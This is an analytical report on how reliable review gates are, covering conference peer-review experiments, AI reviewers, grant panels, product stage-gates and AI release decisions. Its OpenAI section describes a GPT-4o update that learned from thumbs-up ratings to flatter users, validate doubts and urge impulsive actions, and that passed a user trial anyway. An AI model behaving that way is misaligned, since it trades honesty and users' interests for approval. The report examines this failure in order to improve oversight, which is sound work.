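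Selectivity explains only part of the disagreement about the top papers. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, fitted a simple model to the two experiments. In their model, a rerun repeats about half of the accepted list. If reviewers' average scores alone decide which papers get special attention, a rerun repeats 24% of those picks. The figure drops to 11% when the model also includes noise from the chairs, who consider other things, such as how many people a paper might interest. (Arbuzov and colleagues chose the amount of noise to match the 2021 result, so the 11% is not independent evidence.)

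The same arithmetic applies to rejections when a gate approves almost everything, because rejections are then rare. NeurIPS reviewers can flag a paper for a separate ethics review. In the 2021 experiment, one set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with three in common. They agreed on 96% of papers, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.11.

### What the committees disagreed about

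Many of the papers that split the committees in 2021 were borderline. The organisers later showed area chairs and their supervisors what the other committee had written, and received answers about 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. The disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% if nearly matching decisions count as agreement when the area chair was willing to change them.

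Splits over 24 other papers were harder to dismiss, because the reviewers on each committee agreed among themselves but reached the opposite decision from the other committee. Sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. These would have been false approvals if only the accepting committee had reviewed them.

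Authors may have added to the disagreement. They were supposed to reply to both committees, but for 50 papers they replied only to the one that had given the higher average score. Only two of those papers were accepted in the end, so this cannot account for many of the splits.

Reviewers also noticed different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used an AI model to break the reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 experiment into separate points. Only 34% of the points also came up in the other committee's reviews, even counting loose matches, and 81% of all the issues were each raised by only one reviewer. When ethics committees reviewed the same study, most themes in a typical review were also missing from most of the other reviews.

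Some of the criticisms were wrong. An AI model also checked the reviewers' concrete points against 101 papers and found that 18% of the points contradicted the paper. For example, one reviewer complained that a paper never mentioned a study that it discussed. The model checked the final versions of the papers, so a few of these complaints may have been fair when the reviewers made them.

### An estimate for another conference

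Sending papers to two committees in the 2021 experiment added about 10% to the conference's reviewing work. In *The Review Lottery*, published in October, Huang (2026) tried to estimate the same disagreement without duplicate reviews, using public data from ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The data cover 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025.

Huang fitted a model that splits the variation in scores into paper quality, which affects every reviewer's score for a paper, and noise, which differs from reviewer to reviewer. A second model, fitted to past decisions, predicts whether a paper is accepted from the average and spread of its scores. Huang then simulated two new committees for each paper and counted how often their decisions differed.

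Quality accounted for 38% to 58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year. With each year's usual number of reviewers, the simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers. Huang found no robust trend over the nine years. Disagreement between committees of a fixed size seemed to rise, but about two-thirds of the increase came from authors withdrawing more of their weak papers, which left a larger share of borderline papers.

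These estimates are compatible with the 2014 experiment, but that is a weak test because the 95% confidence interval for its disagreement rate runs from 19% to 33%. The 2021 experiment is a stricter test, and its committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, excluding withdrawn ones. Huang's method gives 24.0% if each committee had three reviewers and 21.9% if it had four. Chance could explain the difference from 26.6% with three reviewers, but not with four. Four was probably the usual number, so the ICLR figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

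Huang suggests two reasons for this. Reviewers discuss a paper before settling on final scores, and the model attributes the resulting agreement to paper quality. The model also assumes that area chairs' decisions are perfectly predictable from the scores. Adding some randomness to those decisions raises the four-reviewer estimate to 25.7%. The check could also have missed a much larger error, since a version of the model in which quality explains only 20% of the variation would have passed.

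### Grants and journals

Experiments with grant applications support the idea that discussion makes a panel look more reliable than it is. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier and colleagues (2017) recruited experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, and had four panels score the same applications. After discussing an application, members of a panel agreed more, but the panels agreed less with each other. The members of a unanimous panel may therefore have persuaded each other of a view that another panel would not share.

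Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, examined the scores and written critiques that 43 reviewers gave to 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality, as two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. Reviewers also differed in how they turned strengths and weaknesses into scores, despite having the same instructions.

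However, all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so they were probably more alike in quality than a normal batch, which lowers measured agreement. The result shows how poorly reviewers can rank strong applications against each other, which is much of what a competitive funder needs them to do. They might still agree about which applications are bad. Cole and colleagues (1981), cited by Liu and colleagues, tested a wider range of proposals. They had new reviewers assess 150 applications to the US National Science Foundation and found that funding depended heavily on which reviewers an applicant got.

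*A reliability-generalization study of journal peer reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17 and the average intraclass correlation was 0.34. Studies with more manuscripts tended to find less agreement, so the small studies may have overstated how much reviewers agree. The average kappa is about half the NeurIPS figure, but it measures agreement between individual reviewers, whereas the NeurIPS figure measures agreement between committees that each pooled several opinions.

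Recent data on individual conference reviewers look similar. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI-assisted reviewing, reports chance-corrected agreement among human reviewers of 0.32 to 0.37 at ICLR and 0.18 to 0.26 at NeurIPS. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different reviewers preferred the same paper in a pair from the same conference. Across 46 conferences, reviewers agreed 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

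### Whether reviewers pick the better papers

Peer review offers an unusual chance to study false rejections, because authors often publish rejected papers elsewhere. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citation counts for the papers submitted to it. They found all 414 accepted papers and 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones.

Among accepted papers, the reviewers' scores were essentially uncorrelated with later citations (a correlation of 0.05, with a standard error about as large). Among rejected papers the correlation was 0.22, which is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

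A correlation of 0.22 seems too weak to call "good". But these numbers may understate how informative the scores are, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range makes any correlation smaller. The rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could not find may well have been the weakest, and including them might have strengthened the correlation.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of merit, and reviewers were not asked to predict them in the main score. Their answers to a separate question about a paper's likely impact correlated slightly better with citations, at 0.16. The best predictor was how confident reviewers said they were in their own review, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers find easier to use.

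### People who review with AI

Conferences receive so many papers that they struggle to find enough qualified reviewers. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, NeurIPS had 30,709 submissions in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2021. Many reviewers have turned to AI. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Detection software had labelled 21% of the reviews as AI-generated.

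A randomised experiment at ICML 2026, a third large machine learning conference, tested whether rules about AI use change the outcome. Among papers whose authors were willing to allow some AI assistance, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly moved 1,686 to reviewers who were forbidden to use AI. Reviewers of the other 15,191 could use it to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper.

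The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers reviewed under the ban on AI use and 26.5% of those reviewed under the permissive rule. Average scores were almost identical, though reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer. Many reviewers broke the rules, which weakened the comparison. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted using it in a way the rule did not allow.

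The experiment did not test AI as a replacement for human reviewers. It also provides little evidence about consistency or accuracy, because two groups of reviewers can accept the same share of papers and still choose different ones.

### AI reviewers agree with each other

In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers working alone by imitating the NeurIPS experiments with four models from OpenAI and Google. Each model compared papers in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into a ranking and accepted the top quarter. Models from the same company disagreed less often than the human committees at NeurIPS. Many pairs of models from different companies also disagreed less often than the committees, but some agreed less than they would have by chance.

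This comparison favours the AI models. Each of their rankings drew on up to 20,000 comparisons between papers, which averages out a lot of noise, while a human committee had only a few reviews of each paper. Zhao and colleagues also compared two runs of the same model, which is more like asking one person twice than asking two committees.

AI reviewers agree with each other much more than they agree with people. Baumann and colleagues had AI models review 60 ICLR papers and found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different models, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found a similar gap when AI models judged the quality of individual review comments. On whether a comment was significant, chance-corrected agreement was 0.83 to 0.88 between models and 0.43 to 0.55 between models and human experts.

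### AI reviewers who seldom reject

Many AI reviewers are also lenient. In the ICLR test by Baumann and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT gave papers an average score of 7.3, Anthropic's Claude gave 6.1 and human reviewers gave 4.3. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) looked for phrases such as "highly recommend" in reviews of ICLR papers. Such phrases appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by Meta's Llama, 16 of 50 by GPT and 44 of 192 by people.

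*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that the gap between AI and human scores was largest for weak papers, so the AI reviews would have recommended accepting papers that people would reject. If an AI reviewer scored every paper two points too high, a conference could correct for it by raising the pass mark. No pass mark can fully correct for inflation that is greatest for weak papers, because it brings their scores closer to those of papers that should be accepted.

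AI reviewers' leniency varies by role and by model. The same study found that AI models tended to be harsher than people when they wrote the meta-review, which sums up the reviews and recommends a decision. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested three models on 300 ICLR papers. Google's Gemini was generous even to some rejected papers, but the OpenAI and Claude models scored rejected papers much as people did. All three gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones. Human scores also separated the papers chosen for talks from the other accepted papers, but none of the models' scores did.

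Zhao and colleagues could not have detected leniency in their experiment, because they made every model accept exactly a quarter of the papers.

### Why this agreement does not establish accuracy

AI models learn from much of the same text and may pick up similar preferences, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

One such preference may be for writing by other AI models. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers built on several different models all tended to favour AI-written papers. People then compared 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had scored the AI-written paper much higher. They judged the human-written paper better in 57% of cases and the AI-written one better in 33%. The sample is small and includes only the most extreme cases, but the study shows how switching to a different company's model could fail to remove a bias.

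Human scores also predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did. Baumann and colleagues looked at 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher human score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time, but a higher AI score only 71% of the time. The area chairs based their decisions partly on the human reviews, so this is not strong evidence that the human reviewers were more accurate. Most of these papers probably also had more human reviews than AI reviews, which would make the human average less noisy.

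Planted errors give a better test because the right answer is known. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The errors, which included wrong calculations and misreported citations, ranged from subtle slips to blatant contradictions. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12%. Most of the AI reviewers raised few false alarms on papers without planted errors.

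People can do badly on this kind of test too. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted. The two tests used different flaws, so their results do not show whether AI or human reviewers are better at finding errors.

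## Product development gates that fail to stop weak projects

Companies that develop new products review the same project at several gates, spending more on it and learning more about it each time. Research on these gates therefore examines whether approvers change their minds when new evidence suggests they should not continue a project they already approved. This question rarely comes up in research on ethics committees and journals, which usually judge a proposal before anyone knows how it will turn out.

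Many companies use a stage-gate process, which the management scholar Robert Cooper described in 1990. *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* (Schmidt, 1996) sets out a typical version with five stages. In each stage, specialists from departments such as marketing, engineering and finance gather information and forecast how the product will perform. Each stage is preceded by a gate, where managers compare the forecasts with set criteria. A project must meet some of these criteria, while others only count in its favour.

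In Cooper's process, the managers can then let the project continue ("go"), end it ("kill"), pause it ("hold") or send it back for more work ("recycle"). Each stage usually costs more than the one before, up to full production and launch, so a company saves the most by stopping a weak project early.

Companies often fail to stop weak projects. Stage-Gate, the consultancy that promotes Cooper's method, lists "projects that are never killed" among the common symptoms of poor project governance. Schmidt cites surveys from several countries in which between 33% and 45% of new products failed. Most of the failed products had presumably passed an internal review. But these figures don't show how often the reviewers were wrong, because a project can be worth approving and still fail.

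### Thirty-five employees and 99 ideas

Researchers seldom give the same product project to several panels, so there is little direct evidence about how consistent their decisions are. The closest evidence comes from the start of the process, when a company chooses which ideas to develop. Onarheim and Christensen (2011), in *Idea Screening in Engineering Design Using Employee-Driven Wisdom of the Crowds*, asked 35 employees of Coloplast, a maker of disposable medical equipment, whether the company should invest in developing each of 99 product ideas from its own workshops.

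The most generous employee said yes to 67 ideas and the strictest to 15. Every idea got at least one vote, but none got all 35.

Onarheim and Christensen considered the agreement satisfactory because the intraclass correlation was 0.87. That figure seems to describe the average of all 35 employees' answers, which is much more stable than one person's. A standard formula converts between the two:

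reliability of an average of *k* raters = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the reliability of a single rater. With 35 raters, an average reliability of 0.87 requires an *r* of only about 0.16. The spread of votes leads to a similar result. Two employees picked at random would agree on about 58% of the ideas, compared with 51% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.14. That is close to the average of 0.17 for journal reviewers. The workshops had already screened out some weak ideas, which probably made agreement harder.

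A team of seven senior marketers also spent a day discussing the ideas and chose 12 for development. The employees' pooled votes correlated with the team's choices, and more strongly when only the most experienced employees' votes were counted. But there was only one team, so nobody knows whether a second would have chosen the same 12.

Employees tended to vote for ideas they had worked on themselves. This bias disappeared in the pooled vote because different employees favoured different ideas.

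A panel may also treat the same project differently depending on when it comes up. In *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions*, Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues (2021) found that panels funding research and development (R&D) projects were less likely to fund a project that came up after one they had funded. A project's place on the agenda is unrelated to its merit, so these decisions are inconsistent even when the same people make all of them.

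### Continuing after bad news

Most research on product gates concerns escalation of commitment, which means continuing to back a project after evidence that it should stop. In a typical experiment, participants approve an imaginary project, receive bad news about it, and decide whether to continue. The experimenters write the bad news so that stopping is the right answer, so they can count false approvals but not how often the same people would stop a good project.

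Boulding, Morgan and Staelin ran a well-known experiment of this kind in 1997, with senior managers who had to decide whether to keep a disappointing new product. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, report that between 45% and 100% of the managers kept it, depending on the condition. By contrast, all 20 academic experts who received the financial information for the second decision chose to stop. (The 2006 article also reports that 27 of 41 managers in the earlier study's control group stopped, which does not fit the range it gives, so the exact percentages are uncertain.)

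Schmidt followed decisions across several gates. In this experiment, 285 business people from executive MBA programmes made decisions about a failing project at three stages of its development. They all received the same performance information, but Schmidt varied three other things:

- whether the participant was personally responsible for starting the project
- whether the product was highly innovative
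- whether the information came from a credible source.

Participants were generally more committed to the project, and more willing to continue it, if they had started it or if the product was innovative. The credibility of the source made no difference. Commitment generally fell from one stage to the next, so participants responded to the bad news. But responsibility for starting the project and the product's innovativeness affected them as much at the end as at the beginning.

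Schmidt and Calantone (1998), in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, compared managers in charge of a highly innovative product with managers in charge of a slightly smaller and cheaper version of an existing one. Both products had the same forecasts, which fell further below the company's targets at each stage. Managers of the innovative product were more optimistic about it and more likely to take it to market.

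Some of that optimism could be reasonable, since forecasts are probably less reliable for a product unlike anything already on sale. But the forecasts did not favour the innovative product, and a company that is this lenient with its most exciting projects will be slowest to stop the projects it understands least.

### Responsibility or first impressions

Personal responsibility could lead to escalation in two ways. Managers might continue with a project they know is failing to avoid losing face, or they might read new evidence too favourably because the original decision was theirs. Escalation could also happen without personal responsibility, because anyone who starts with a high opinion of a product may not lower it enough when bad news arrives.

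Biyalogorsky and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They asked 142 MBA students and mid-level managers to consider a company's plan to spend $2.5 million on launching an improved valve for trucks. In the scenario, some participants decided whether to launch, knowing that success would put them on the fast track to senior management, and then became the product's brand manager. The others only gave anonymous opinions to a boss who made the decision, then spent the next two years on a different project.

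Everyone then learned that the valve's market share was much smaller than expected because of a production problem the company could not fix. The company could sell the equipment for a guaranteed sum substantially larger than what it could expect to earn by continuing. Even so, 68 of the 130 participants in the final analysis (52%) kept the product. The analysis excluded 12 people who had rejected the launch or whose forecasts suggested they would have done so.

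Participants who had made the launch decision were more likely to continue with the product. But the effect of responsibility was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12) after the researchers controlled for what each participant now believed about the product's prospects. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

The researchers then tested whether the beliefs themselves were biased. For market share, their model was

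new belief = *a* × new information + *b* × old belief + *c* × old overall opinion of the product

Participants can reasonably combine new information with an old belief about market share, so *a* and *b* can both be positive. But *c* should be zero, because general enthusiasm for a product is not evidence about how many people bought it. If *c* is positive, the participant's enthusiasm has distorted the new estimate. The researchers also checked whether participants decided that market share mattered less after getting bad news about it, although the news gave them no reason to.

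Biyalogorsky and colleagues concluded that escalation came mainly from misusing early positive beliefs, and that people could escalate without having been involved in the original decision. If they are right, replacing the original approver may achieve little when the new approver has already accepted the optimistic case for the project.

A gatekeeper's professional background may also affect escalation. Weeth, Prigge and Homburg (2019), in *The Role of Departmental Thought Worlds in Shaping Escalation of Commitment*, compared the outlooks of different departments, especially marketing and R&D. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026), in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, summarise the finding that people are more likely to escalate their commitment to a project that suits their outlook, as an exploratory project suits someone with an R&D orientation.

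### How weak projects survived at Sony Ericsson

Participants in these experiments get clear bad news on time, but in a real company someone has to find it. *Stage-Gate Escalation*, a study of how the former phone maker Sony Ericsson allocated resources to its projects, describes three ways a weak project can get through a process designed to keep early commitments small.

Early in a project, nobody knows enough to disprove the business case. For example, a team might want to build a phone with a new kind of camera and forecast two million sales. Managers at the first gate may find the number optimistic, but they have no evidence against it. Since the next stage is cheap, they let the team continue and expect a later gate to catch any problem.

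Evidence that could disprove the forecast becomes easier to get later in the project, but by then people are concentrating on finishing it, which discourages them from updating the business case. Mobile networks might already be telling the company's sales staff that they will order only half as many phones as planned. If nobody adds this to the business case, managers at the next gate will still see a forecast of two million.

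When a team does lower its forecast, the project gets more attention from the rest of the organisation, which appears to make stopping it less likely. One plausible reason is that senior managers who take an interest in a troubled project start looking for ways to rescue it.

The researchers found the same pattern in data from a second company. The evidence that attention causes projects to survive is still weaker than the evidence from the experiments, because the study covered only two companies and did not assign projects to different conditions. But the study reveals a problem that the experiments could not. Schmidt's participants received a new forecast at every stage, so they became less committed as the forecasts got worse. A manager who reads an outdated business case has no such reason to reconsider, and could approve a bad project while judging the documents sensibly.

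A 1993 study by Conlon and Garland, cited in Liang's *The goal is attainable* (2021), found that people became keener to continue a project as it neared completion, whether or not they were responsible for it.

### Charts and outside advice

Behrens (2011), in *Decision Making in Innovation Portfolio Management*, tested two ways of helping managers stop weak projects. The participants were 137 managers who worked on innovation projects at German companies. They decided whether to launch an imaginary product with poor prospects, and those who launched it decided two years later whether to continue.

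One group saw only the basic project data. A second group also read a leading consulting firm's advice to stop the project. A third saw the data in bubble diagrams and a colour-coded ranking, and a fourth got both the charts and the advice.

| Help for managers | Stopped before launch | Stopped after launch, among those who launched | Stopped at either point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 14% | 22% |
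| Consultant's advice | 30% | 24% | 47% |
| Charts | 42% | 24% | 56% |
| Both | 44% | 36% | 64% |

Before launch, all three kinds of help made managers significantly more likely to stop. The charts seem to have worked at least as well as the explicit advice, which some managers rejected because they doubted the consultants' qualifications. But 36% of the managers who received both the charts and the advice still launched the product and then kept it on the market.

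Behrens and Ernst (2014) concluded in *What Keeps Managers Away from a Losing Course of Action?*, the journal version of the study, that using both kinds of help together had the strongest effect, but the evidence for this is thin. Before launch, 44% of managers with both stopped the project, compared with 42% of those with only the charts. With fewer than 40 people in each group, that difference is too small to show that the combination worked better.

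Behrens also concluded that the charts or advice work better before launch than after it. That may be true, but the managers who reached the second decision had already seen this help and not been persuaded, so they would probably have been harder to convince at any stage.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment included only a bad project. The results would have been the same whether the charts and advice helped managers recognise bad projects or made them more cautious about every project. To tell which, Behrens would have needed to show managers good projects too and count how many they stopped.

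### A new decision-maker and a preset limit

Two other remedies are to bring in someone new for the later decision or to agree in advance on a result that will end the project. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin recommended both in 1997. Liang tested them together in a version of the same valve case and found that setting such a limit in advance can backfire.

In the first experiment, 128 MBA students decided whether to continue the valve. Some had launched it themselves, while others came in only for this decision. Half of the students learned that the valve needed a market share of at least 25%. Its share had slipped from 25.25% to 23.75%. The table shows how many students continued anyway.

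| Who made the decision | With the 25% minimum | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Student who had launched the valve | 77% | 67% |
| New decision-maker | 69% | 36% |

Without a minimum, the new decision-makers were about half as likely to continue as the students who had launched the valve. With a minimum, they continued more often and lost most of this advantage. The students who had launched the valve also continued slightly more often with a minimum, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

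Liang attributes this to the minimum becoming a goal. A market share of 23.75% looks poor against the company's original ambitions but only narrowly misses a minimum of 25%. Students who knew about the minimum rated the same performance less harshly and thought the company's objective was easier to reach.

Liang then repeated the experiment with worse figures, a minimum of 10% and an actual share of 9.5%. This time, the instructions said the company should terminate the project if its share fell below the minimum. Among the new decision-makers, 56% of those given the rule continued the project despite it, compared with 25% of those without the rule.

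Stopping rules may still be useful. According to Liang, earlier experiments found that they reduce escalation, and the new ones tested only narrow misses. A market share of 12% against a minimum of 25% might have led to very different decisions. The students could also ignore the rule without consequences, which made it closer to an advisory review than an effective gate. A rule that stopped the project automatically, or required someone outside the project to approve any exception, would make a near miss harder to excuse.

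Companies may rarely try such rules. Liang cites a 2014 study by Sarangee and colleagues in which no product team reported using one.

Who sets the limit may also matter. Nickel and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which participants escalated most when they had set a goal themselves, less when someone assigned it to them, and least when they inherited it. This gives a company some reason not to let project teams write their own minimum standards for approval, although the study was not about such standards.

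### When continuing is the right decision

Some researchers doubt that escalation is always a mistake. In 1987, Bowen asked in the subtitle of an article whether such cases are "decision dilemmas or decision errors". Bad news often leaves the outcome uncertain, so a manager who continues may be making a reasonable bet.

Suppose a company has already spent $8 million on a project. Finishing it would cost another $2 million and give a 30% chance of earning $10 million. The $8 million is gone either way, so it should not affect the decision. Continuing would bring in $3 million on average, $1 million more than the remaining cost, so it is worthwhile even though the project will probably fail.

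If the company continued ten such projects, it would expect seven to fail even though every approval was correct. Someone who looked only at the outcomes might conclude that its gate was wrong 70% of the time. The failure rates Schmidt cites could include many reasonable bets like these.

The objection has much more force against Behrens's experiment than against the valve experiment by Biyalogorsky and colleagues. Behrens told managers that the project had a 45% chance of not making a positive return, which leaves a 55% chance that it would, so launching it was not obviously foolish. In the valve experiment, the company could get more money for certain by stopping than it could expect by continuing, yet about half of the participants continued. At Sony Ericsson, nobody can say how many of the surviving projects managers should have stopped.

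A company that makes its gates stricter in response to escalation may start to lose good projects. *Get fat fast* examines this danger for projects whose workload people usually underestimate at the start. Such a project is likely to fall behind its plan even if the product is good, so managers who treat every delay as a warning could stop it because of a fault in the plan. In *The changing context of innovation management*, Trott, Baxter and colleagues accept that stage-gate has been extremely successful in many settings but question whether it suits every project.

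Nickel and colleagues note that companies often recognise that they wrongly stopped a promising project only when a competitor succeeds with a similar product or the market changes. Managers' memories of such mistakes can still affect later decisions. In the researchers' two experiments, with 302 participants in total, remembering a project they had continued for too long made some managers less likely to continue with a failing one again. Remembering a promising project they had stopped too early made others more likely to do so, particularly those who focus more on gains than on avoiding losses. Two managers could therefore read the same forecast and decide differently because of what went wrong on their last project.

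## Release decisions at AI companies

AI companies seldom publish enough about a release decision for outsiders to reconstruct it, but two cases are good exceptions. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update, a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI has admitted that the decision to release it was wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do the work of a junior AI researcher. That judgment was probably right, but it rested on weak evidence.

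### How OpenAI approved a flattering model

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each, staff tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into a single model, and tested that model before launch. The April update included adjustments meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and newer data.

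Unlike the prompt edit that bypassed review at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, this update went through its developer's usual checks. OpenAI described them a week after the launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model comes across in long conversations with experienced staff | Some testers felt the model was slightly off |
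| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects like suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| Small trial with users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work had not yet produced a test to run on new updates. The expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

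OpenAI's approvers had good numbers for the update, but testers felt vaguely uneasy about it. The approvers launched it because users in the trial had responded well. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI later wrote that the testers "were picking up on a blind spot" in its other measurements.

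### Why the good numbers misled the approvers

The user trial was less independent of the model's training than it looked, because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. One of the adjustments had added such ratings to the signals OpenAI trained the model on. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in such a trial even if its answers haven't improved. Users may also enjoy a flattering answer without noticing that it was bad advice.

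Even with hindsight, it is hard to tell whether the approvers should have listened to the testers, because OpenAI's account does not include how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose one update in 20 is harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of harmful updates and 20% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would feel uneasy about 40 harmful ones and 190 harmless ones. Only 17% of the updates that worried them would be harmful, so an approver who overruled them would usually be right.

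Even so, in this invented example an update has a 17% chance of being harmful if testers are uneasy about it, compared with 5% for updates overall. That may not be enough to reject the update, but it is a good reason to spend a few more days finding out what is bothering them. OpenAI described its decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it. A targeted test for whatever had changed in the model's tone might have caught the sycophancy before launch.

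### How good changes can combine badly

OpenAI's early assessment was that each adjustment had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several weighted reward signals, for example for correctness, safety and pleasing users. Training then makes answers with a high total score more likely. OpenAI believes the adjustments weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

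Some invented numbers show how each adjustment could pass its own test. Suppose the main signal gives a flattering answer 10 points less than a frank one, while the other signals give it 3 points more. Flattery then loses by 7 points. Now add three adjustments that each favour flattery by 3 points:

| Adjustments included | Flattering answer's score compared with a frank one |
|---|---|
| None | −7 |
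| Any one | −4 |
| Any two | −1 |
| All three | +2 |

An engineer who tested the three adjustments one at a time or in pairs would find that the model still preferred frank answers, but with all three together, training would start to favour flattery.

Real effects are unlikely to add up this neatly, and OpenAI did not report how much each adjustment contributed. It thought the thumbs-up ratings had probably amplified the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

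A company cannot test every combination of adjustments, since just ten adjustments can form 1,013 combinations of two or more. It can test the final combination, as OpenAI did. The interaction between adjustments may explain how the model became sycophantic, but the release review failed because nobody had measured sycophancy in the finished model. Reviewers who approve prompt edits or code one piece at a time need a similar check on the whole system, and it has to measure the relevant behaviors.

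### What OpenAI promised to change

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability, invented facts and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions, and even if a user trial looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and said it might let volunteers try some models before launch. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It said it would announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

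The sycophancy tests should make OpenAI less likely to repeat the same mistake. Giving more weight to testers' impressions is probably the more useful change, because the next problem may be one that nobody has thought to measure. But it could also lead OpenAI to reject more harmless updates, since testers will sometimes be uneasy about them. To find out whether its release decisions have become more accurate, OpenAI would have to record how often testers' doubts stop a launch and investigate whether those doubts were justified.

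### Sixteen employees and one question

Anthropic assesses whether its models could do AI research because such models might speed up AI progress so much that the company could no longer assess or control the risks. When it released Claude Opus 4.6, its rules included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes how the company made the decision. One team tested the model and wrote a report, and another team reviewed and criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model had crossed the threshold.

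Anthropic had built tests to help rule out that a model could replace a researcher. If a model scored below a test's limit, the company could be fairly confident that it was not capable enough. But Opus 4.6 exceeded the limits on most of the tests. On one set of research tasks, it scored 0.613 against a limit of 0.6. In another test, it used experimental software to make a piece of code run 427 times faster, well above the limit of 300. The tests could therefore no longer rule out that the model could replace a researcher, but they did not prove that it could, because a researcher's work includes long and poorly defined projects.

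Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and act). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

Two of these employees picked at random would have had a 46% chance of disagreeing about whether replacement was unlikely. That is similar to the 41% disagreement rate among the British ethics committees that reviewed the same trial involving premature babies. But the employees were thinking about their own areas of work, so some could have given different answers and all been right.

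Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely", partly because some of their answers seemed to contradict each other. For example, someone might have answered that the model could replace a researcher but also that it probably couldn't handle week-long tasks, even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. In the system card, it reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

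Some employees thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job and that it sometimes finished a junior researcher's week-long task in less than a day with some hand-holding. But they found that it missed simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans when it got new information, and lost track of context in large codebases. The employees estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

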